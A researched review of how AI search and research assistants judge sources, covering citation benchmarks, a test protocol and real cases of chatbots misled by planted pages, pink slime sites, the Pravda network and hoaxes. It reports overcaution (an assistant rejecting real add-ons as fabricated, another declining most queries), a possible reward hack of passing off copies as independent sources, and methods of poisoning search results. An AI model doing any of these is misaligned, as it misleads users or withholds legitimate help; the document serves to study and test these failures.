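Real answers seldom reached the later steps, so Zhao and colleagues made training examples by rewriting answers and, where necessary, adding documents to the search results. They also had to remove shortcuts from these examples. In early data, about 81% of the answers that failed step 6 used emphatic language, so a model could have learned to penalize a confident tone instead of poor reasoning. The researchers then required a neutral tone.

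A small model, Qwen3 4B, was trained first on a larger model's explanations and then by rewarding correct verdicts. On a benchmark of 1,160 checked examples, the share it graded exactly right rose from 38.3% to 54.7% after the first stage and 83.9% after the second. This grader was then used to train an agent based on Qwen3 8B. The search results were fixed, so the agent could learn only to write better answers from them.

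On 512 questions graded by a separate judge model, the agent's average grade rose from 2.83 before training to 4.19 afterwards, and the share of answers graded at least 5 rose from 19.1% to 40.2%. Much of this improvement came from learning to cite, as the number of answers that failed step 1 fell from 186 to 20. Among answers that reached step 3, the share that failed it because their sources had a common origin fell only from 43% to 35%. Among those that reached step 4, the share that overlooked a conflict fell from 39% to 35%. These comparisons are rough because more answers reached these steps after training, but the agent seems to have learned much more about citing sources than about judging them.

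Rewarding this procedure can also encourage bad habits. The reward doesn't depend on whether the answer is true, so Zhao and colleagues recommend using it alongside a check for correctness. If all the supporting search results have one origin, no honest answer can get past step 3, and an agent could get a higher reward by passing off copies as independent. The reward can also undervalue a good answer. One page from a drug regulator is enough to show that the regulator approved a drug, but an answer citing only that page would fail step 2.

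Judging sources includes tracing where evidence came from and recognizing conflicts, neither of which requires a ranking. Step 6, however, includes grader instructions that rank official regulatory documents first, followed by independent research institutions, credible media, company communications and personal blogs. The grader should also consider how recent and how direct the evidence is, and may admit that it can't settle the question.

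These other criteria don't always protect against a bad ranking. If a captured health agency changed its verdict on the supplement without new research, its page would be both the most official and the most recent source. An agent that trusted the page over the registered trial could then get full marks, unless the grader also checked what new evidence the agency had.

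## Testing an assistant's judgement of sources

Zhao and colleagues' agent learned much more about citing sources than about judging them, so developers need tests that measure the two skills separately. For any citation, a test can check whether the cited page exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether the source is credible.

Suppose an assistant says that the supplement lowers blood pressure and links to the news article on page 4. The link works and the article makes that claim, so the citation passes the checks for existence and support. But the claim rests on a retracted trial.

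### What most citation tests measure

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models by having them write research reports, then checking whether each citation had a working link, led to a relevant page and supported the claim. Among the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were relevant, but only 39% to 77% of citations supported their claims. The counting was strict, because a citation at the end of a passage had to support every uncited sentence before it.

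Onweller and colleagues found that raising the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150 reduced the share of citations whose source supported the claim, from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The shares with working links and with relevant pages both stayed above 92%, so a test of those alone would have missed the decline. The researchers call their measure of support "factual accuracy", but a false claim passes if the cited page contains the same error.

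*DeepTRACE*, by Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues, splits an answer into statements and records which sources each statement cites and which actually support it. If four of an answer's seven citations point to a page that supports the statement, its citation accuracy is 4/7, or 57%. In August 2025, the researchers put 303 questions to public search and research products. GPT-5's deep research left 12.5% of its relevant statements without support from any listed source, while Perplexity's left 97.5%. These figures are rough, because an AI model judged support and its verdicts correlated only moderately with people's (0.62).

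None of the eight DeepTRACE measures rates the sources, and the researchers did not check whether the answers were right. One measure could penalize good research because it finds the smallest set of sources that could support all the supported statements and treats the rest as unnecessary. A second independent trial that confirmed the first would therefore count as unnecessary, just as a copied press release would.

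*DREAM* (Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 15 pairs of claims to show that checking whether a source supports a claim doesn't establish whether the claim is true. Each pair had one true claim and one false claim, each with a page supporting it. The researchers replaced more and more of the true claims with false ones. The citation score used by DeepResearch Bench, another benchmark, never changed, because every claim still matched its page.

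DREAM also searches for evidence beyond the cited pages, and its factuality score fell as the false claims increased. When Ben Avraham and colleagues tested three openly published research agents, the one with the best citation score (15.9 out of 100) had the worst factuality score (44.6). Another scored 4.8 for citations and 58.2 for factuality. But DREAM's fact check relies on a model that searches the web and weighs what it finds, which is the same ability being tested. When checking claims about the supplement, that model could find the same ten pages and be misled by the same copies.

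A benchmark can also fail to penalize outdated evidence. On 20 fast-changing questions, reports limited to sources from before January 2025 and reports with sources up to December 2025 both scored 50.0 for comprehensiveness on DeepResearch Bench. On a checklist that DREAM's agent compiled from current sources, the reports with older sources scored 44.8 and those with newer sources scored 79.4.

In their survey of AI systems that do science, Ding and colleagues conclude that no current benchmark checks the whole chain from claim to citation, to source passage, to the reliability of the source. They cite an experiment in which a few planted passages changed a system's answers about 90% of the time, though every citation in such an answer could still be real and accurate.

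In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) tested whether a cited page supported each statement and whether that page belonged to a website with a good rating. This is nearly a full check of whether statements rest on reliable sources, but it judges reliability by the website rather than the article.

| Test | Does the page exist? | Does it support the claim? | Does the source deserve belief? |
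|---|---|---|---|
| Onweller and colleagues | Scored | Scored | Not scored |
| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | Unreachable pages left out | Scored | Not scored |
| Ben Avraham and colleagues | Not scored separately | Scored | One score per website |
| Vykopal and colleagues | Not scored separately | Scored | One rating per website |

### One false article in first place

In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) tested belief more directly by building small invented internets. They had GPT-5 generate four worlds with 15,476 articles on 77 websites, of which 43% had low credibility by design. Because the people, laws and organizations were invented, a model couldn't recall the answers from training. The researchers also dropped any question that GPT-5 answered correctly without searching in at least two of four attempts, which left 587 questions.

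Each model answered every question ten times with ordinary search, then ten more times with one false article placed first in its first set of results. The false article contained invented statistics, studies or quotations, but all the true articles remained available. One question was about the maximum fine under an invented law. Four articles gave the figure as $2.5 million. The false article gave $8.7 million, cited a nonexistent study, and described the true figure as a common mistake.

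| Who answered | Correct with ordinary search | Correct with the false article first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |
| o4-mini | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| o1-mini | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| People (50 questions) | 98% | 93% |

The prompt told the models to be sceptical and compare sources, and they could use their tools for up to 100 rounds. Yet they searched hardly more when the false article was present. GPT-5 averaged 6.61 tool calls per question with it and 6.45 without. In one run, GPT-4o searched once, read the false article and answered $8.7 million with 90% confidence. GPT-5 sometimes read five or six articles, including true ones, and still gave the false figure. More searching would not have been enough in those runs, because the model already had the evidence it needed.

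The human results show that people could answer the questions from the available articles, but they are weaker evidence of how well people resist false articles. The sample came from one world, and people answered each question under both conditions, so some may have remembered their first answer.

The experiment also can't separate the effect of the false article from the effect of its position, because Shah and Ozgur never placed it lower in the results. They left out websites of moderate credibility after models in pilot runs had trouble telling these from good and bad ones. An assistant has to deal with many such sites on the real web.

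All six models were OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to current assistants. Repeating the test on newer models is harder because the researchers withheld much of the material, fearing that others could use the method to mass-produce plausible falsehoods. Newer models do not seem immune, since Xiao and Yu found an effect of order in a group that included Opus 5.

### Tests of newer models

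*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, most of them from 2026, on 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. Each model answered every question once with real search results and six times with results that included manipulated pages promoting a product or service. An answer failed if it recommended what those pages promoted.

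The failure rate averaged 13.4% but varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never failed, GPT-5.4 mini failed in 0.8% of cases, and Gemini 3 Flash failed in 31.4%. These rates aren't comparable with the *Synthetic Web* results, because a model's training may already cover real products well enough for it to reject a bad recommendation. GPT-5.4 mini averaged only 1.4 searches per question, and Chen and colleagues suspect that GPT models relied more on their training than on their search results. An assistant that ignored its search results could pass this test and still be useless for questions about recent events.

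A model that makes no errors in *n* independent trials could still have a true error rate as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no errors in 264 trials, which would put the limit at about 1% if the trials were independent. But they used only 44 questions, and if the model tends to respond similarly each time it is asked the same question, the limit is closer to 3/44, or 7%.

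Counting only outright recommendations misses smaller effects. When a model did not recommend the promoted product, its answer still moved substantially towards recommending it in 2.5% to 15% of cases, depending on the kind of manipulation. Models were also poor at judging their manipulated answers afterwards. On consumer technology questions, they rated the credibility of their own successfully manipulated answers at 0.61 out of 1 on average, while a separate AI judge rated the same answers at 0.30.

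The researchers also varied the number and order of the manipulated pages in tests on Gemini 3 Flash. In one set of tests, the failure rate rose from 39% to 77% when there were three apparently separate sources instead of one. Repeating a single source or changing its position made little difference. The search tool usually gave the model the text of every result at once, which may explain why order mattered less than in Xiao and Yu's experiment, where models often failed to open the right document.

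Claude Sonnet 4.6 did much worse on a test of false exclusion. The researchers gave it ten requests to recommend add-ons for OpenClaw, a real AI assistant. Nobody had manipulated the search results, but Claude rejected OpenClaw or its add-ons as fabricated or unsafe in eight cases and gave no useful answer in any of the ten. GPT-5.4 mini gave sensible answers to all ten. When the researchers planted pages about an invented add-on, Claude always rejected it and GPT-5.4 mini always recommended installing it.

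Claude's false exclusions may be specific to OpenClaw, since it made none in 11 similar tests of other software. Claude also stopped rejecting OpenClaw when the add-on only had to read information and not act on it, though it still gave few useful answers. Ten requests are too few to establish a general rate. But Claude's record in the main test was perfect, so that test alone would not have revealed the false exclusions.

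### Audits of live products

Vykopal and colleagues tested four chat assistants through their ordinary web pages in the second half of 2025. They used 100 claims that fact-checkers had debunked, covering health, climate change, US politics, the war in Ukraine and local issues. They asked about each claim in six ways, three as someone checking it and three as someone who believed it. They then looked up the websites the assistants cited, mainly in Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings.

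| Assistant | Credible sources | Non-credible sources | Conversations citing a disinformation site | Different websites cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.2% | 2.3% | 14% | 1,863 |
| GPT-5 | 71.4% | 2.0% | 15% | 2,425 |
| Perplexity | 86.3% | 0.7% | 3.5% | 754 |
| Qwen Chat | 80.0% | 1.1% | 4% | 1,130 |

Users can encounter non-credible sources often even when these make up a small share of an assistant's citations. Only 2% of GPT-5's sources were non-credible, but it cited about 20 per conversation, and 15% of its conversations included a disinformation site. An answer can also rely heavily on non-credible sources. When Qwen Chat cited at least one, such sources supported about 60% of the factual statements in its response.

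The claims were also relatively easy to check, because fact-checkers had already published articles about them. Fact-checking sites accounted for 35% of Perplexity's citations and 27% of GPT-4o's. An assistant that finds such an article doesn't have to weigh the evidence itself, but no such article exists for most questions about supplements.

In 58 of its 600 conversations, GPT-5 switched to a mode that reasons for longer before answering. Its sources were 86% credible in those conversations and 70% credible in the others. Longer reasoning may help an assistant choose sources, but the product switched modes automatically, so the difference could also come from the claims discussed in those conversations.

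Ceron and colleagues measured source credibility on real users' questions, with three models from 2026. Between 63% and 77% of the rated sources were highly credible, depending on the model and the type of question. These are the results for factual questions, where an automated fact-checker scored accuracy.

| Model | Highly credible sources | Accuracy (0 to 1) | Different websites retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
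| GPT-5.4 | 77.0% | 0.896 | 802 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67.1% | 0.852 | 5,844 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 63.2% | 0.916 | 4,950 |

Gemini had the lowest share of highly credible sources but the most accurate answers. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, and their accuracy differed only slightly. Still, these results give developers no reason to use a credibility score instead of checking answers.

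### What domain ratings leave out

Both audits rate websites, or domains, and leave unrated ones out of the score. If an assistant cites 100 websites, of which 80 are unrated and 19 of the other 20 are rated credible, it scores 95%, even though the audit hasn't assessed most of its sources. A new site posing as a local newspaper, like those in NewsGuard's election test, wouldn't lower the score until somebody rated it.

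The omissions also affect some users more than others. Ceron and colleagues point out that the ratings they used cover only Western sources and would need replacing for a test in other languages. If a user in Nairobi asks about the city's water supply, the best sources may be Kenyan newspapers that this score ignores, while an assistant that cited an American newspaper's summary of their reporting would get credit. A developer who trained an assistant to raise its score could teach it to prefer the summary.

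In Vykopal and colleagues' audit, all four assistants cited a lower share of credible sources for local claims (66% to 79%) than for health claims. This may be because the assistants found worse sources for local claims or because the raters assessed fewer of the good ones, and we can't tell which from the score.

Even a website with a perfect rating publishes some wrong articles. DREAM includes a score for source credibility, but it first shortens each source's web address to the main domain, so every paper in a journal gets the same score, even if it has been retracted.

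Copies make this worse. Suppose the journals, newspapers and health agency all have good ratings, and the patient forum counts as social media, which Vykopal and colleagues class as mixed.

| Answer | Pages cited | Credible sources |
|---|---|---|
| The supplement lowers blood pressure | 2, 4, 5, 6 and 7 | 5 of 5 (100%) |
| It probably doesn't, though some patients report dizziness | 1, 8 and 9 | 2 of 3 (67%) |

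The better answer gets the lower score. All five sources for the worse answer depend on one retracted trial. The better answer loses a third of its score for citing the forum, even though the assistant used it only for a possible side effect.

Domain ratings are still an easy way to detect known bad sites. Vykopal and colleagues found about 130 citations of disinformation sources in answers about the war in Ukraine, roughly three-quarters of them tied to Russian propaganda outlets. Such a result would show a developer what to fix. A high score is much less informative, because an assistant could get 100% by searching only ten famous websites.

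### A test protocol

A better test starts with a fixed set of pages and a question with a known answer. The tester then changes one thing at a time and compares the assistant's answers.

| Version | What the tester changes | What a good assistant does |
|---|---|---|
| Names swapped | Two sources exchange names, with the text unchanged | Changes its answer only as far as the sources' records on the subject justify |
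| Order changed | The same results appear in a different order | Gives the same answer |
| Copies added | One report appears several times, including in new wording | Gives the same answer with the same confidence |
| Independent reports added | Separate studies reach the same result | Becomes more confident |
| Evidence withdrawn | A retraction notice appears on a respected journal's paper | Stops counting the paper as evidence |
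| Sound evidence hidden | The only sound evidence moves to a low-ranked page on an obscure site | Finds the page and uses it |
| Sound evidence removed | No sound evidence remains | Reports that the evidence is insufficient |

Several of these versions are useful only in combination. An assistant that ignored all agreement between sources would pass the version with added copies but fail the one with independent reports. An assistant that always said the evidence was insufficient would pass the last version but fail those with independent reports and hidden evidence.

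Source-swap studies already put different source names on identical texts, but the name should affect the assistant's judgement only when the assistant has to trust the source about something it can't check in the text itself.

Hidden evidence must also show some sign of quality that the assistant can check. For example, an obscure page might report a trial whose registration number and number of participants match a public register. If the page contained only an anonymous assertion, the assistant could be right to exclude it, and the tester would be penalizing good judgement.

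The tester should run the assistant with and without each important page, because citations don't reliably show which pages affected an answer. If removing a misleading page changes a wrong answer to the right one, the assistant had relied on that page. If removing the only sound page changes nothing, the assistant wasn't using it. Answers also vary by chance, so each version needs several runs, as in Shah and Ozgur's experiment. The tester can then calculate two error rates:

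false acceptance rate = (questions on which the assistant relied on a misleading page) / (questions with a misleading page)

false exclusion rate = (questions on which it failed to use a sound page it needed) / (questions with such a page)

The remaining measure is calibration, which is how well an assistant's stated confidence matches how often it is right. One common measure is the Brier score:

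Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

In the Brier score, the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and lower scores are better. Suppose an assistant is right 18% of the time, about as often as GPT-5 was when the false article came first. If it always states 90% confidence, its Brier score is 0.18 × 0.1² + 0.82 × 0.9², or about 0.67. If it always states 18%, it scores about 0.15. It gives as many wrong answers, but it warns users that each answer is probably wrong. The tester should calculate the score separately for each version, because good calibration on easy questions could otherwise hide severe overconfidence when a misleading page is present.

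Invented publishers have no record to judge, so a full test also needs real sources and questions that later events have settled, such as whether a trial's result held up when others repeated the trial. The tester has to limit the search to pages from before the question was settled, and use questions settled after the model's training ended, so that the answer is in neither the search results nor the training data.

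The finished product also needs testing, not just the model inside it. Chen and colleagues found that running models inside OpenClaw reduced DeepSeek V4 Flash's failure rate from 20.1% to 12.9% but raised Gemini 3 Flash's from 31.4% to 34.1%.

### How a strict assistant can win the wrong test

Suppose a developer tests two assistants on 200 questions. For 100 of them, a misleading page ranks first and well-known websites have the right answer. For the other 100, the only sound evidence is on an obscure website. One assistant is strict and uses almost only well-known websites. The other is careful and checks what each page contains, but is sometimes fooled.

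| | Strict assistant | Careful assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Relied on the misleading page | 2 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Failed to use the obscure page | 90 of 100 | 15 of 100 |
| Right answers in total | 108 of 200 (54%) | 175 of 200 (88%) |

A benchmark with only the first 100 questions would rank the strict assistant first, with a false acceptance rate of 2% against 10%. It would not measure the 90 false exclusions that the same strictness causes. An assistant that rejected every page would score even better, with no false acceptances.

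The strict assistant could still be the better choice if false acceptances do enough harm. Let *h* be the harm from relying on a misleading page, with the harm from missing a sound one set at 1. Over the 200 questions, the strict assistant causes 2*h* + 90 units of harm and the careful one causes 10*h* + 15. The strict assistant does less harm only if *h* is greater than 75/8, or about 9.4.

The result also depends on the mix of questions. If only 5 questions in 100 needed an obscure page and the other 95 came with a misleading one, the strict assistant would cause 1.9*h* + 4.5 units of harm and the careful one 9.5*h* + 0.75. The strict assistant would then do less harm whenever *h* was above about 0.5, which includes the case where the two errors are equally bad. Before choosing between the assistants, the developer needs to sample real users' questions and estimate how many depend on evidence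 that only an obscure source has published.

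## Cases in which automated source filtering failed

Journalists, researchers and rating companies have repeatedly caught publicly available AI assistants relying on bad sources about elections, wars and shopping. In most of these cases, the assistant trusted a site that posed as something else, relied on the only pages about an obscure subject, or took a joke literally. There are far fewer documented cases of filters excluding good material, and most involve older filters that weren't research assistants.

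### Sites posing as something else

Partisan groups run websites that look like local newspapers, and journalists call these sites *pink slime*. Nearly half of the chatbot answers in NewsGuard's September 2026 election audit cited one. NewsGuard's analysts published the results in Politico, and Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) quotes the rate for each chatbot. The rates are consistent with 24 answers per chatbot.

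| Chatbot | Answers citing a pink slime site |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 17 of 24 (70.8%) |
| Copilot | 13 of 24 (54.2%) |
| Perplexity | 13 of 24 (54.2%) |
| Claude | 12 of 24 (50.0%) |
| Gemini | 10 of 24 (41.7%) |
| Meta AI | 9 of 24 (37.5%) |
| Grok | 7 of 24 (29.2%) |

The gap between ChatGPT and Grok is probably not due to chance, but the smaller differences mean little with so few answers. Pink slime sites were the only sources cited in the text of 7.7% of all answers, although those answers listed other links at the end.

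Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. The analysts think this may be because the left-leaning sites posted much more often. If so, posting volume skewed which sources the chatbots used, since a site that covers a Senate race every day will match more questions about it than a newspaper that covers it once a week.

A little lateral reading can expose such sites. The Alaska Navigator's web address dates from 20 March 2026, according to News From The States, but the site has an article dated January. The site's source code shows that someone added the article with FakerPress, a tool for generating dummy content. Ad disclosures on Meta's platforms identify the operator as One Nation, which runs at least five similar sites in other states with important Senate races. Novaknown describes One Nation as Republican-aligned and names American Independent Media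 as the owner of another site, The Alaska Independent. The Juneau Independent, a real local newspaper, reported on these sites in August, seven weeks before the audit came out.

As a seller of ratings, NewsGuard benefits from publicizing the problem, and Novaknown notes that Politico didn't independently replicate the audit.

One person can have a similar effect. Ben Torres Ezrick used AI to build the Ballot Brief, an election website meant to influence chatbots' answers. *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) reports that Washington Post journalists found ChatGPT cited the site in 22% of answers to election questions and Copilot in 75%. Claude at first used established voter guides from nonprofits, but in the second round of tests it frequently linked to the Ballot Brief, so a product that passes such a test can fail it soon afterwards.

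These are counts of citations, not errors, and a page on the Ballot Brief may well be accurate. The site was probably cited often because it answers voters' questions in roughly the words they use. An assistant could have checked who runs the site and whether an official election office or a nonprofit guide gives the same answer.

AI assistants have also sent shoppers to fake shops. Podqi, a brand-protection company, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy 151 brands, whether the brands shipped abroad and what their regional websites were. The Verge reported the results in November 2026. The assistants gave 6,795 answers, according to Antipov (2026) in *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины*. Perplexity showed a risky site in 15% of its answers, ChatGPT in 8% and Gemini in 4%, according to Landymore (2026) in *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending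 Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*. Some of these sites impersonated real retailers, some revived defunct ones and others sold knockoffs.

Of the answers that showed a risky site, 57% recommended it, 34% listed it without comment and only 9% warned the shopper. Assistants did worse on smaller brands and on questions about regional websites. A small brand has fewer genuine pages to compete with the fake ones, and people expect a regional shop to have an unfamiliar address. An assistant could start from the brand's main website and recommend only the regional shops it links to.

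The British shoe and handbag retailer Russell & Bromley went into administration in January 2026, and the clothing company Next absorbed it, leaving no official Russell & Bromley site. Futurism reports that when people asked ChatGPT for the brand's popular bags, it recommended fraudulent copies of the shop's website. An assistant that looks for the most official-looking site can pick a fake when no real one exists, instead of saying that the shop has closed.

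### Topics on which little else is published

Researchers call a subject with few reliable pages a *data void*. A search on such a subject still returns results, and an assistant may mistake the best of several poor pages for a good source.

The BBC journalist Thomas Germain created a data void and filled it himself. He published "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on his personal website, citing a recent South Dakota contest that he had invented. Although the site gets little traffic, as he told Scientific American in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, ChatGPT and Google were soon repeating his claim to be a champion. In *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, Germain says the work took 20 minutes.

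No method based on agreement could have caught this, because no other page contradicted Germain. The assistant could have noticed that his own website was the only evidence for his victory, and that no other source mentioned a contest with several well-known competitors. It could then have answered that Germain claims to have won but that nobody else has reported the contest.

The companies corrected the answers after the story appeared. When Gizmodo asked again, Google's AI answered that no prominent tech journalists were known for competitive hot dog eating, and ChatGPT no longer credited Germain either. With some prodding, Google's AI described a case of fabricated blog posts, but it didn't name the journalist or link to his blog or BBC report, so users still couldn't check what had happened. Correcting one answer also doesn't prevent the same failure with another invented contest.

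Much larger operations may depend on the same weakness. The Pravda network is a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites. They only republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The Decoder reports that one of the sites gets fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, concluded that the network appeared to be aimed at chatbots rather than people. Flooding the web with text for language models to learn from or find in searches is called *LLM grooming*.

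In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the Pravda network's false claims in a third of their answers. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues disputed this in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, 2025).

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Questions | 15 false stories, each raised in a neutral, a leading and a malicious way | Prompts about Kremlin-linked claims, including some of NewsGuard's |
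| Answers repeating a false claim | 33% | 5% |
| Answers linking to the network | 12% (56 of 450) | 8% |
| Explanation | Grooming | Data voids |

Part of the gap between 33% and 5% comes from NewsGuard's malicious prompts, which imitated someone who wanted help spreading the false story. A chatbot that complies with such a prompt has failed, but it may not have treated the story as true. The two studies also tested different sets of chatbots at different times, and Alyukov and colleagues describe their study as small. The shares of answers that linked to the network are much closer, so the two sides disagree less about how often chatbots find these sites than about why they find them and how they use them.

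Alyukov and colleagues found that links to Pravda domains were concentrated in answers to questions that mainstream outlets had hardly covered, and that chatbots usually flagged the sites as unverified or disputed. Their appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type*, includes a question from NewsGuard's set about whether Ukraine's president had banned the social network Truth Social. That question produced no links to Pravda domains because fact-checkers had already covered the story.

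The two explanations are compatible, because the network's owners may want to influence every answer but succeed only where better sources are missing. Lawfare describes how a false story can spread through fringe outlets until its distinctive terms fill the search results for a subject. The inventor of such a story also coins the terms people will search for, and at first only the inventor's own pages contain them.

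Blocking the network would help under either explanation, since its pages only repeat other people's claims. But a blocklist wouldn't supply the missing reliable sources, and the assistant might then rely on another poor page. The assistant also needs to recognize when it has found too little evidence to answer.

Current chatbots seem fairly good at debunking foreign propaganda. In July 2026, the American public broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard tested six chatbots on 15 false stories that Russia, China or Iran had spread since December 2025, asking about each story once neutrally and once as if it were true. On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). When the researchers asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT told the user what had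 been claimed and why to doubt it. It answered that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, not audited data.

NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary search engines. It counted a chatbot as failing if its answer didn't challenge the false story at all, and a search as failing if the only relevant links on the first page repeated the story. The chatbots failed less often than the search engines, but the AI summaries above the search results failed more often. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, while Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of the stories they appeared for.

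One failure involved both a data void and an impersonated source. Asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in France had stayed there illegally, Meta AI attributed the claim to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never reported it. Pro-Russian websites had spread a video that imitated the magazine's branding. Meta AI's caveat that it couldn't find official confirmation appeared only in the sixth paragraph of its answer. It could have caught the error by looking for the report on the magazine's own website. Meta replied that it has protections at every stage and that the work will never be done.

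Claude cited state-aligned sources more often in answers that failed than in answers that succeeded. Those sources may have caused the failures, or a lack of better pages may have caused both the failures and the citations. Morgan Wack, who studies political persuasion at the University of Zurich, has found that AI tools make more errors when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. Anthropic replied that it designs Claude to note when claims are disputed or sources conflict.

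Google objected that many of the answers NPR counted as failures contained useful context and links, and that the questions were rare. Their rarity is a fair reason not to treat these rates as typical, but data voids mostly arise on rare questions, so a test of common questions would miss most of them. Microsoft replied that its answers were grounded in search results and encouraged users to check the sources. After NPR shared the failed questions, Bing stopped producing summaries for them, which prevents the errors but also leaves users without a correction.

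Mike Caulfield, who studies digital literacy at the University of Washington, recommends asking a chatbot to look at the evidence again, because the second answer is usually better. Developers could build this step into an assistant. Caulfield has also seen false stories that only a Turkish page had debunked. An assistant should therefore search in other languages before concluding that nobody has checked a claim.

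Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that several AI models gave misinformation about false claims both before and after it published articles correcting those claims.

Reliable sources on a new event are scarce at first. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video, probably AI-generated, falsely accused the Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its claims, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Journalists need hours or days to investigate such an accusation. Until they have done so, an assistant that finds only a video of unknown origin should describe the claim as unconfirmed or leave it out.

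### Jokes and forum posts taken literally

Google introduced AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, to all American users in May 2024. Within days, people were sharing absurd answers. One was to add about an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue to pizza sauce to stop the cheese sliding off. That advice came from a joke a Reddit user had posted eleven years earlier. Another was to eat at least one small rock a day, which came from the satirical newspaper *The Onion*.

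Both pages were highly relevant because they answered the question directly and in similar words. The rock article also had a misleading address, because a company that makes geological software had republished it on its own website. An assistant that traced the article to *The Onion* would have recognized the joke. It could also have checked whether any cook or food-safety agency recommended the glue.

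Liz Reid, Google's head of search, replied at the end of the month. She said hardly anyone had asked how many rocks to eat before the screenshots spread, so little serious material existed on the subject. She also said many of the other screenshots were fake. Google had made more than a dozen changes, including better detection of nonsensical questions and limits on satire and on forum posts that could give misleading advice.

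AI Overviews have improved since then. In NPR's test, 27 of the 30 questions produced an overview, and most of these overviews debunked the false story. But the hot dog hoax shows that Google's AI could still present one person's joke as fact nearly two years later.

Less obvious errors also remain. Readers already knew that the glue advice was wrong, but few would notice a wrong dose. NPR cites a paper from Washington University in St. Louis in which about one in nine factual claims in AI Overviews had no support in the cited sources. Most of these claims lacked a citation, and a small fraction were fabricated. Google replied that its overviews sometimes draw on several pages at once.

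Google's limits on forum posts have a cost too, because forums often contain authentic first-hand information, as Reid acknowledged.

### Good material shut out

Some of the best evidence of false exclusion comes from filters that select training text for language models. They affect what a model can learn rather than which pages it cites, but they make the same kind of error. C4, a large collection of web text that Google released for training, left out every page containing any word on a list of obscene and otherwise "bad" words. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge et al., 2021) examined a sample of 100,000 excluded pages and found that only about 31% belonged to groups that were largely sexual. Others were about medicine, science, law or politics.

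The list also removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those in White American English. A classifier assigned the dialects, so the figures are approximate, but the gap is too large to dismiss. The filter rejected a page for a single listed word, regardless of how the writer had used it. Its developers could have discovered this by reading a few hundred of the rejected pages.

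More sophisticated filters can also select for style rather than quality. OpenAI chose some of GPT-3's training text with a classifier that favoured pages resembling Wikipedia, books and other text the company considered good. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt this filter and ran it on articles from American high school newspapers. The filter gave higher scores to newspapers from larger schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas.

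Those students may have written more polished articles, but polish is a poor guide to accuracy. The researchers found that the filter's scores didn't correspond to a news source's factual accuracy or a book's literary awards. A research assistant that judged pages by their prose could likewise underrate a small-town newspaper and favour a seller who had paid for good copywriting. Comparing the scores with an independent measure of accuracy would expose the problem.

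Facebook used human judgement as well as software, but it also discounted good material. In November 2021, the medical journal *BMJ* published an investigation into poor practices at Ventavia, a contractor that ran a few of the sites in Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine trial. The article relied on a former employee's account and internal documents. Lead Stories, a fact-checking company that worked with Facebook, rated it "missing context". Facebook warned readers who tried to share the article that it could mislead people, and told some of them that repeatedly sharing false information could reduce the reach of their posts.

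The *BMJ*'s editors complained in an open letter to Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that the fact-check was "inaccurate, incompetent and irresponsible" and hadn't identified anything false in the article. Facebook referred the journal to Lead Stories, which stood by its rating. Lead Stories was reasonably concerned that opponents of vaccines were using the investigation to dismiss the whole trial, most of which took place at other sites. But an article doesn't become unreliable because people misuse it. Facebook could have avoided the problem by distinguishing articles with factual errors from accurate ones that readers might over-interpret.

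AI research assistants have also wrongly excluded sources. In early 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked them to identify each article. For every excerpt, a Google search returned the original article in its first three results. The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, according to CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*.

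Many of these misses were not caused by publishers blocking crawlers. None of the 20 publishers blocked Copilot's crawler, but Copilot declined more questions than it answered. The *San Francisco Chronicle* allowed OpenAI's search crawler, and its owner had a partnership with the company, but ChatGPT identified only one of the newspaper's ten articles. Ten publishers allowed Gemini's crawler, but Gemini gave one completely correct answer in the entire test.

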